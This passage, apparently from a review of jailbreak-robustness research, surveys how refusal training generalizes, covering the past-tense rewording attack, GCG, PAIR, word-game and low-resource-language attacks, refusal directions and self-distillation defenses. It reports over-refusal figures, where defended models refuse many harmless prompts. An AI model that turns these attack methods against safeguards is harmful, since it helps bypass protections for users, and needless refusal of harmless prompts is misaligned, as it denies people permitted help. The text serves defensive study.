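| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Shifted embeddings only | 47.5% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Shifted rewordings and shifted plain requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

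Training on rewordings alone worked well against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, but human jailbreaks and GCG still succeeded on more than half the requests. Training on shifted embeddings alone largely stopped human jailbreaks and GCG, but PAP still succeeded on 47.5% of requests. Training on both worked well against all six attacks, five of which were not used in training.

This is a real gain, but it is weaker evidence of generalization than five untrained attacks might seem to provide, because most of them resemble one of the two training ingredients. PAIR and TAP both reword the request with a language model, much as PAP does. GCG, like the embedding shifts, uses an optimizer to push the model toward a harmful opening. The paper's measurements support this reading, since the shifted rewordings were closer overall to GCG prompts than the other training attacks were. None of the test attacks in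 this comparison translates or encodes the request.

GCG was the most successful of the remaining attacks, and adding a small share of GCG prompts to the training reduced its success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%. Training with these prompts took nearly eight times as long. If the model trained without them had already learned to recognize harm in any form, adding them should have made less difference.

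How rewordings and shifted embeddings are combined also matters. A variant that trained on each separately, without ever shifting the embeddings of a reworded request, had an attack success rate of 22.5% in the last column, compared with 15.0% for the combined version. That difference is only three requests out of 40, but the combined version also did better at most other mixing ratios. As with R2D2, the training attacks needed updating as the model changed. When the researchers prepared them all in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, the rate for any attack was 52.5%, compared with 25% when they generated attacks during training.

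Small samples make some of these rates unreliable. Three runs of PAIR against a model trained only on shifted embeddings had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. Results for the combined method varied less. In a larger test of 240 requests, PAIR succeeded against it 4.5% of the time, and at least one of the attacks worked on 6.7% of requests. This test omitted GCG because of the computation it requires.

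The combined training also increased over-refusal. Zephyr answered 74.0% of the 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8% before the training. Training on rewordings alone left this figure at 94.0%. For Llama 3 8B, the combined training reduced it from 98.0% to 40.0%. A model that refuses most harmless prompts with alarming wording may be relying on that wording, which would also help it against many attacks.

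### Training on undisguised requests alone

The *AttentionSwitch* defense did almost as well after training on plain harmful requests alone as after training on three families. Among these experiments, this result is the strongest evidence against the view that coverage alone explains the results.

The defense leaves the language model's own parameters fixed. It selects 20% of the attention heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor that depends on the text:

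factor = exp(λ × tanh(q · w / √d + b)), with λ = log 5

Here q is the head's query, a list of d numbers that determines which earlier parts of the text the head draws on, and w and b are learned. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 1/5 and 5, so the defense can weaken or strengthen a head but never reverse its output. It can strengthen a head for one prompt and weaken the same head for another. Training chooses the heads and their factors together. The defense acts only while the model reads the prompt.

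The plain-request version learned from 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were paired with refusals based on ones the unmodified model already gave. The defense therefore brings out an existing tendency to refuse, whereas R2D2 had to create one in a model without chat training.

Whether the result shows generalization depends on how different the test attacks are. Six of the nine add optimized strings to a request, including GCG and four of the other string attacks in HarmBench. Because each is counted separately, this one family makes up two thirds of the average. Grouping the six gives the following rejection rates, averaged over five models, with 235 ready-made prompts per attack and one answer per prompt.

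| Test prompts | No defense | Trained on plain requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Six optimized-string attacks | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% |

The strings were weak attacks, since the undefended models already rejected about three quarters of them. The last two rows are more informative. Rejection rose by 37 percentage points for human jailbreaks and by 45 for PAIR, although the training data contained neither. Both rates are now close to the rate for plain requests, as we would expect if robustness generalizes.

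Memorized attack forms are unlikely to explain the results, because 15 plain requests can't contain many of them. For DeepSeek 7B, one of the five models, the version trained on three attack families rejected only 72.8% of human jailbreaks, even though five of its 15 harmful training examples were human jailbreaks. The version trained without any rejected 93.2%.

But those 15 examples are not all the safety training that the models received. Their developers may have already trained them on jailbreaks, so the defense could be strengthening refusals that already covered the test attacks. OpenChat 3.5 is the best check on this, because Mazeika and colleagues list it as a model trained without specific safety measures. Its rejection rate rose from 30.2% to 89.4% for PAIR and from 48.9% to 85.1% for human jailbreaks. Earlier safety training is a less convincing explanation for these gains, though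 OpenChat's training conversations could still have included some refusals.

The defense rejected attacks without refusing everything. The plain-request version answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts and wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models. When all the models' parameters were instead fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 30 examples from three attack families, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks, almost the same share, but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts.

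The nine sets include plain requests, added strings, human jailbreaks and rewrites by another model, but none separately tests ciphers, translations or changes of tense. All the evidence for transfer to a family unlike the training attacks therefore comes from the human jailbreaks and PAIR.

The defense also did worse when attackers could adapt to it. On average, the defended models rejected 81.5% of PAIR prompts refined against them, compared with 93.8% of the ready-made prompts. For OpenChat, the rate fell from 89.4% to 75.3%. That is still well above the undefended model's 30.2%, and the improvement is much larger than R2D2 achieved against the same kind of attack.

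## Harmful requests rewritten in the past tense

The past-tense attack disguises a harmful request by asking how people did something instead of how to do it. To use a harmless example, "How do I repair a bicycle?" becomes "How did people repair bicycles?" This is one of the smallest changes that can disguise a request. It adds no code, invented scenario or odd string of characters, and the answer may be just as useful.

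Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests in the past tense to test how far refusals generalize. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date, but later studies have found the same weakness in newer models.

### The test on ten models

The test used 100 harmful requests from ten categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request as a past-tense question, with a new wording for each of 20 attempts.

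Three judges graded the answers. GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10 for how directly and fully they broke safety guidelines. Llama 3 70B was stricter and counted an answer only if it gave harmful content with specific details that addressed the original request. The third judge, a simple rule, flagged 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to direct requests, while GPT-4 flagged 1% of the same answers, so the rule's results are less informative and do not appear below.

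| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (stricter judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
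| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

For GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, and repeated attempts added only 31 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%. R2D2, which its developers had trained against optimized strings, went from 23% to 98%. Llama 3 8B did best, but its system prompt encouraged it to refuse.

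The past-tense rates were 17 to 42 percentage points lower with the stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, than with GPT-4. R2D2 had the highest rate when GPT-4 was the judge, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had higher rates than R2D2 when Llama 3 70B was. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but even with the stricter judge, almost every model had a much higher rate for past-tense requests than for direct ones.

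A comparison with an older, well-known attack suggests that OpenAI's refusal training covered some attacks but missed the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took GCG strings that other researchers had optimized against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and tried them on two OpenAI models. According to the stricter judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% for the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o.

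This is still not a true held-out test, because outsiders don't know what the developers' training data contained. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They trained Llama 3.1 base models, which had not yet had chat or refusal training, on 30,000 harmless requests and 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests paired with refusals. Past-tense requests appeared only in testing. With one answer per prompt, direct requests succeeded 3.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model, and past-tense requests succeeded 50% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 1.5% and 40%.

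More training on direct requests seems to have given some protection against past-tense requests, which the training did not include, although far less than it gave against direct requests. When Wang and colleagues used a smaller training set, with 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, the past-tense rates were 66% and 69%.

### Why the past works better than the future

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated their test with requests rewritten in the future tense, again with 20 attempts and GPT-4 as judge. These rewrites succeeded on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded less often than past-tense rewrites for every model in the table, though the gap was only four points for R2D2. With the stricter judge, future-tense rewrites succeeded more often on R2D2, at 65% compared with 56% for the past tense.

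The paper offers two explanations for the difference between tenses. One is that the refusal training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones. The other is that models may have learned to treat questions about history as harmless and questions about the future as possible plans.

An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling the refusal data. A tester would train three copies of a base model on refusals of the same harmful requests. The first would see only direct requests, the second would also see past-tense versions, and the third would see the same number of future-tense versions instead of the past-tense ones. The tester would then try new past-tense and future-tense requests on all three.

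If the mix of refusal data causes the difference between tenses, the copy trained only on direct requests should do about equally badly in both, and the copy trained on past-tense refusals should do worse on the future tense. If models have instead learned that history is harmless, the copy trained only on direct requests should still do worse on the past tense. Models would probably have learned this in pretraining or from the many harmless history questions that chat models are trained to answer, so the tester should also vary the number of those questions. Wang and colleagues used models similar to the copy trained only on direct requests, but did not test them on the future tense.

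Later work partly supports the idea that models mistake past-tense requests for harmless questions. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, rewrote harmful requests with five kinds of grammatical change, including a change to the past tense. They then asked four models, in a multiple-choice question, what the user wanted. The models chose "general knowledge" for 94% to 99% of the rewritten requests, but chose a harmful aim for at least 99% of the originals.

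Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, looked for attention heads that were active in successful past-tense attacks but not in failed ones. With 20 attempts per request, switching these heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in four open models. Switching off random heads lowered it by only one or two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activity of one of the selected heads could be used to distinguish past-tense from present-tense prompts with about 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Tense therefore seems to affect refusal directly, although most of the attack's success remained after the heads were switched off.

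These results show how models treat past-tense requests but not how they came to do so. A shortage of past-tense refusals in the training data could produce the same answers and attention heads.

Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on helpful answers to 500 everyday questions rewritten with the same five grammatical changes. In a test with 50 harmful requests rewritten in these ways, the success rate rose from 56% to 100% for Qwen 2.5 and from 48% to 96% for Llama 3.1. Learning to answer harmless questions in a certain form may therefore make a model answer harmful ones in that form. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in general, so measuring how much the form contributed would require a comparison with a model trained on the same questions in ordinary wording.

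The past tense itself may also matter less than the distance it puts between the user and the act. Ding and colleagues found that setting the request in a hypothetical or fictional context, or asking why the act succeeds, usually worked at least as well as changing the tense. For GPT-4.1, the past tense succeeded on 45% of one set of 100 requests, while each of the other two changes succeeded on 73%. This is some evidence against the suggestion that models find hypothetical events more suspicious than past ones, although the hypothetical versions also added some context.

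### Repairing the gap with past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion next tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests. They randomly split the 100 harmful requests in half. They made 394 past-tense rewordings of the requests in one half, paired each with the same short refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They used the other half for testing.

To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations. They kept the number of refusals at 394 and varied the number of conversations, so a 2% share of refusals means about 19,300 conversations and a 30% share means about 900. The success rates below are based on up to 20 attempts, with GPT-4 as judge. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless prompts on similar topics that the model refused.

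| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% in the first row comes from all 100 requests, while the other success rates come from the 50 test requests. That difference can't explain a fall to zero. With only 50 requests, though, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

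The 2% mix may be the most useful in practice because it cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds and raised over-refusal by only three percentage points. Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher attack success rate than the 2% mix, 27%, and refused 19% of the harmless prompts.

The test requests asked for things that did not appear in the past-tense training examples, so the model had learned to extend its refusals to a new grammatical form rather than just memorizing forbidden questions. This is evidence that the past tense is not too subtle for refusal training to handle, and it suggests that the original training contained too few past-tense examples.

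But the data was split by request, not by attack family, so the training and test prompts all used the past tense and came from the same rewriting model. The low attack success rates show that the fine-tuned models learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test these models on the future tense, encoded text or any other family, so the experiment can't show whether the models got better at recognizing harm in general.

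The experiment also lacked benign twins, in this case harmless questions in the past tense. A model that refused every question about how people once did something would score 0% in the attack column. The over-refusal test would largely miss this fault because it used a standard set of harmless prompts that had not been rewritten in the past tense. The ordinary conversations probably made the model less likely to learn this rule, but only a test with harmless history questions could confirm that.

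The repair was less successful when Park and colleagues repeated it on four open models. With a 5% share of refusals, the past-tense attack still succeeded on 21% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 47% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 21% for OLMo 2 7B, again with 20 attempts. The success rate fell to 0% for Gemma 2 9B, but that model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 72.2 to 43.1. A 30% share reduced the success rate to 8% or less for all four models, but Qwen then refused 98.5% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 12.9%.

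*ASGuard* also includes the missing test on other attack families. In their own repair, Park and colleagues first train a rescaling of the output of the attention heads they had linked to the past-tense attack. They then fine-tune the model on refusals with the rescaling in place, and finally remove it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the success rate of the past-tense attack from 42% to 8%. It also lowered the success rate of GCG from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak, which recasts requests in formal logic, from 30% to 15%.

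This looks like generalization, because neither attack changes the tense. However, the repaired model refused 66.8% of the harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 28.9%, so over-refusal may explain part of the gain. The past-tense result may also be too favorable, because Park and colleagues drew at least some of the training prompts from the 100 requests they used for testing.

### Reasoning models and newer releases

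OpenAI trained its o1 models, released in 2024, to reason about its safety policy before answering. With 20 attempts per request, the past-tense attack still succeeded on 84% of requests for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview. Under the stricter judge, the success rate was 50% for both models.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many of these answers were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest. A model might give general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself, or leave out the details of a recipe. In the successful attacks they examined, the model noted in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was about the past. If the summaries reflect the actual reasoning, the model recognized the possible harm in these cases but gave too much weight to the historical wording.

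A separate filter blocked some prompts before they reached the o1 models. It blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. The low success rates for direct requests are therefore partly due to the filter, and rewriting requests in the past tense got many of them past both the filter and the models' own refusals.

Models from 2025 were still vulnerable to a single attempt. Ding and colleagues tested each model with one past-tense version of each request from a set of 50 and a set of 100. The success rates on the two sets were 54% and 56% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 72% and 45% for GPT-4.1, and 68% and 56% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Direct requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted several older attacks almost completely, including PAIR, which succeeded on none of the requests.

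In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found similar rates in 11 models, also with one attempt. On one set of 100 requests, past-tense rewrites succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-5, 61% on o3, 62% on o4-mini, 73% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 61% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate is close to the 57% from two years earlier, although the requests and the judge were different. On the 100 requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used, the average over all 11 models was 58.8%.

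The result for o3 stands out because none of the seven other attacks in that comparison succeeded on more than 8% of requests. Those attacks included ciphers, fictional scenarios and requests hidden in computer code. OpenAI may have trained o3 to resist those kinds of disguise but not past-tense rewording, or the judge may have counted too many historical answers as harmful.

The attack also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports success rates of 83% for Google's Gemini Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% for the older open model Stable Diffusion XL. The future tense was again less effective. These rates are not comparable with those for text, because the attack strengthens the historical framing after each refusal. The paper also gives lower averages over the three models, 33.8% for a single rewording and 62.3% when the framing is strengthened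 after refusals. It relies on one judge throughout. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests based on US criminal law, reports that the past tense lowered the refusal rate of Gemma 2B, a small language model, from 92.4% to 62.9%.

### When the question really is about history

If rewording a harmful request in the past tense turns it into a real historical question, answering it is not necessarily a failure of refusal training. For example, a student may want to know how forgers worked in the 1920s, and there is nothing wrong with answering. "General knowledge," the option the models chose in Ding and colleagues' test, would then be a fair reading of the question.

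Some rewordings clearly change what the user is asking for. If a request for a hateful post is reworded as a question about how people spread hate, the user is now asking for a description instead of the post. This may be one reason the past-tense attack did worse on harassment and disinformation than on hacking and fraud, where a description of the method can be as useful as instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest another reason, that harassment and disinformation requests contain more words that mark them as harmful.

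Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that studies of reworded requests often don't check whether the rewording keeps the harmful intent. They did not test the past tense, but one of their four rewordings turned requests into indirect or hypothetical questions. Their judge counted an answer only if it gave operationally useful harmful content, and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's. With one answer per prompt, this rewording lowered the success rate from 18.9% to 6.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 14.9% to 7.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rewording can therefore get fewer refusals and still produce fewer harmful answers.

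The objection applies most strongly to the newest figures. Xu and colleagues' judge read only the answer, not the original request, and counted the answer as a success if it contained information that someone could plausibly misuse. They acknowledge that their success rates do not show whether the answers were correct or usable. GPT-5's 45% success rate may include many general historical accounts, the kind of partial, harmless answer that OpenAI trained it to give.

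It applies less to the 2024 results. The stricter judge compared each answer with the original request and required specific harmful details, yet it still counted the attack as successful on 65% of the requests to GPT-4o. Working details that the model withholds from a direct request are no safer in an answer to a past-tense one. Either the model should have withheld them both times, or they were harmless and the refusal of the direct request was unnecessary. The model is inconsistent in both cases, but only the first is a security problem.

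People's views on whether a model should answer questions about past crimes depend heavily on the crime. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a model should answer several ambiguous requests, including three about how someone had committed a crime. For a burglary in the news, 47.4% leaned toward an answer and 23.1% toward a refusal. For a hacked website, the figures were 23.2% and 34.7%, and for a bomb made in a school laboratory they were 12.6% and 66.3%. A rule that treats every past-tense question alike would therefore go against many of these preferences.

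A better test would include real history questions on the same subjects as the attacks and grade every answer by how much it helps someone carry out the harmful act. A model that recognizes harm should explain in general terms how a burglary happened, and leave out the details of how a bomb was assembled.

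## Encoded text, word games and languages with little training data

Any model that can hold a conversation can read a question in the past tense, but many cannot read an unfamiliar code, an invented word game or a language they have rarely seen. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the model did not understand the request. Testers need to know how much the model understood before they can draw conclusions about its refusals.

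### Checking that the model can read the request

Let c be the share of harmless requests in the same disguise that the model answers correctly in a comprehension check. Suppose that the model never gives a harmful answer to a request it can't read, and that the harmful requests are as readable as the harmless ones. If m is the measured attack success rate, then

attack success rate among readable requests = m ÷ c

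The invented figures below are for requests written in a code, with one answer per request.

| Model | Measured attack success (m) | Harmless requests answered correctly (c) | Attack success among readable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 96% | 12.5% |
| B | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| B after refusal training | 6% | 15% | 40% |

B can read only about 60 of the 200 harmful requests, and all 24 of its harmful answers come from those 60. After training, B gives half as many harmful answers only because it has become worse at reading the code, and it still answers 40% of the harmful requests it understands. Judging by m alone, we would wrongly conclude that A and B are equally safe and that the training halved B's risk.

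The correction is unreliable when the model can read very little. In the Base64 test by Wei and colleagues, only three of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 32 outcomes were clear, too few to compare it with GPT-4.

Benign twins make good test requests because they can match the harmful ones in length and vocabulary. However, a model may understand a benign twin and still refuse it. Testers can distinguish this over-refusal from a failure to understand by also asking the model to decode or translate the text. They should also check whether the model can write in the same form as the request, since it may understand a question in Swahili but be unable to answer in it.

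A comprehension check matters most when the success rate is low, because the model may have failed to understand the requests. A specific harmful answer already shows that the model understood. But a high success rate can be misleading if the judge counts garbled text as a successful attack, because a model that merely writes a language badly will then look dangerous.

### Word games with adjustable rules

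In a word game, players alter ordinary words by a fixed rule, as children do when they add a syllable to every word to keep a secret. Word games are useful for held-out tests because the tester can change the rule to disguise requests in a new way that is very unlikely to be in anyone's training data. A tester who uses a natural language instead has to choose an existing one, and the model has probably seen some of it.

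In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng and five colleagues (2024) attacked models using existing word games and ones they invented. The attacks succeeded on 93% of requests for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2024, but they show that the models could read the games, since they could not have given harmful answers otherwise.

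The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests in some of the games they had invented. The model still failed to identify harmful content in other games. They concluded that safety training does not generalize across linguistic formats.

This result is close to pure coverage, which is striking because the test was fairly easy. The trained and untrained games belonged to the same attack family, so the model only had to extend its refusals to a new variant. Even if the model had done well, the test would need benign twins written in the games, because a model could pass by treating every game as an attack, much as Akhi's classifier came to treat all encoded text as one. OpenAI has run held-out tests on encoded and non-English requests with deliberative alignment, its method of training models to reason from written safety rules.

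### One refusal mechanism in many languages

Unlike with codes, developers want models to answer ordinary questions in many languages, so refusing everything in Yoruba is not an acceptable defense. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three open models. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to decide whether the model had refused or complied.

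Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 10.0% in Thai, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. In Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 74.0% and Gemma 2 9B with 56.6%. These rates may overstate the harm because a model that misreads a request and answers a different question also counts as complying.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Earlier research on English had found that a single direction in the space of these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses. To find it, a researcher subtracts one average from another:

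r = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests)

The study computed this from 128 requests of each kind per language, at each layer and at several positions at the end of the prompt. It kept the version of r whose removal weakened refusals most. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and x is an activation, the two possible interventions are

removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

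adding the direction: x′ = x + αr, with α between 0 and 1

Removing the English direction made every tested model comply far more often in the other languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked as well, with compliance near or above 90% in almost every language. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. Gemma's fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The directions were nearly parallel across languages.

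These experiments help explain why some harmful Thai requests got through. To refuse such a request, a model must represent it as harmful and turn that representation into a refusal. Adding a direction computed from English produces refusals in Thai, so the model already has a working refusal mechanism there, and the requests that got through did not activate it strongly enough.

The activations support this explanation. In English, harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups overlap more, and the harmful requests that the model answered lie between them. The study measured the separation with a silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to others of its own kind with its distance to the other kind. The score is near 1 for tight groups far apart and near 0 for overlapping groups.

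| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Gemma complies more often when harmful and harmless requests are less separated, but Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German, yet Llama complied with Yoruba requests more than 20 times as often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close together, which raises the score even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones. That may be right, but it means the score can't predict which languages are unsafe.

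There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse before computing the directions. The parallel directions therefore describe requests that the model did treat as harmful, and the requests that slip through might look different. Second, the measurements come from the layer where refusal begins. According to the paper, models seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and earlier in their processing. A model might recognize the harm at an earlier layer and lose that signal before it reaches the layer where refusal begins. In either case, the problem lies before the refusal mechanism.

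If so, strengthening refusals in general should help less than improving what triggers them. A later comparison in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. It tested a defense that steers the model along the refusal direction, and the average attack success rate for Qwen-3-8B over ten languages rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.5%. A different steering strength might have worked better.

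### Training in four languages and testing in ten

Qin and colleagues also ran a true held-out test. They trained Qwen-3-8B on safety questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Six of those languages, including Swahili and Javanese, were absent from the safety training.

For ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to each training question in the question's language, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The table gives attack success rates with one answer per request. The last column is for self-distillation, the method the paper proposes.

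| Language | In the safety training? | Before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13.7% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | Yes | 6.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Italian | No | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
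| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% | 63.8% |

Refusals learned in four languages carried over to new ones, as long as the model had seen plenty of text in them during pretraining. Fine-tuning lowered attack success rates by 60% in Bengali, one of the trained languages, and by 55% to 73% in four untrained languages. It failed in Javanese and Swahili, but missing fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, since the other four untrained languages weren't in that data either.

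The rise in Javanese, from 62 harmful or garbled answers to 113, is too large to be sampling noise. However, it did not appear in a second test with 500 other requests, where the success rate fell from 18.0% to 16.6%. The improvement in Bengali did not appear there either; the rate went from 21.8% to 22.6%. The four better-known untrained languages improved in both tests, so their result is more reliable.

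The Swahili rates should be read differently because the judge counted an answer as a successful attack if it was unsafe or if it was invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant. A model that can't write Swahili therefore fails on almost every request. Qin and colleagues separate the two kinds of answer only for the self-distilled models. For Qwen-3-8B, the 63.8% consists of 57.1% invalid answers and 6.7% unsafe ones. Of the 135 valid answers, 21 (15.6%) were unsafe. That is a better estimate of how often the model fails to refuse in Swahili than 63.8% or 6.7%.

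The original 94.9% may also be mostly garbled text. In one example from the paper, the untrained model misread a Swahili question about selling a daughter for sex as one about money for a wedding, then repeated the same few words. Qin and colleagues label this unsafe reasoning, but the model had not recognized a harmful request to refuse.

Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at understanding Swahili and Bengali. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 28.8% in Swahili and from 63.3% to 49.9% in Bengali. Attacks in Bengali could therefore have succeeded less often partly because the model understood less Bengali, as with model B in the invented example. The knowledge test did not include Javanese.

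### Refusals that made the students less safe

Training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 multilingual safety prompts and fine-tuned three smaller models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B, to imitate its refusals. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Here o1-mini was the teacher and the three smaller models were the students.

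The attack success rate on MultiJail rose for all three students, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. Results in languages absent from the training varied by student. The prompts came from XSafety, which Qin and colleagues also used, so an unusual choice of questions does not explain why the students were unsafe.

Part of the cause appears to be the nuanced "boundary" refusals among o1-mini's answers. In a later experiment in the study, removing these from the training data reduced the harm or even reversed it. A 2026 version of the paper reports that two of the three students then became safer. It also attributes the harm to weaknesses that the students copied from the teacher and amplified, and to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. The students' scores on grade-school mathematics stayed lower even after the refusals were removed.

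The students had received safety training before the distillation. If they had learned a general rule about harmful requests, more examples of refusals should have done no harm. But the wording and type of the refusals mattered a great deal, as we would expect if the students were imitating particular answers.

### Letting the model teach itself from English

Self-distillation builds on the refusal-direction study's finding that the model can refuse in any language it handles reasonably well but recognizes harm best in English. The teacher and the student are two copies of the same model. If the request is in Bengali, the student gets only that text, while the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training adjusts the student so that its next-token predictions match the teacher's, so nobody has to write any refusals.

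The method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = (teacher's confidence) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045, so training hardly changes that token. This weighting lowered the average attack success rate for Qwen-3-8B on MultiJail from 11.3% to 9.9%. Most of the drop from the original 21.7% came from the teacher's extra information.

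For Qwen, self-distillation did better than fine-tuning in nine of the ten languages, although Javanese ended only slightly below where it started. In the second test, Javanese improved much more, from 18.0% to 3.6%.

The Llama 3 8B results are stronger evidence of generalization because the model rarely produced invalid answers. On MultiJail, the attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 6.0% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 11.1% in Javanese, though neither language was in the safety training. Training on text written by the student instead of the teacher lowered the rates further, to 4.1% and 5.1%, while average accuracy on the multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced low attack success rates, but it severely damaged the model's general abilities, reducing accuracy on the same test to 17.7%.

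Qin and colleagues also tested whether the English request was what helped, by giving the teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the instruction to reason. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate over the ten languages was 11.6%, compared with 2.0% for the full method, and accuracy on the knowledge test dropped to 18.6%. A student learns more that carries over to new languages when its teacher works out why to refuse from the English version than when the teacher is given the refusal.

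The researchers don't claim to have shown safety that is independent of language. The method depends on good translations and on a model that already refuses reliably in English. A request that gets past the English refusals would probably get past the student model's too.

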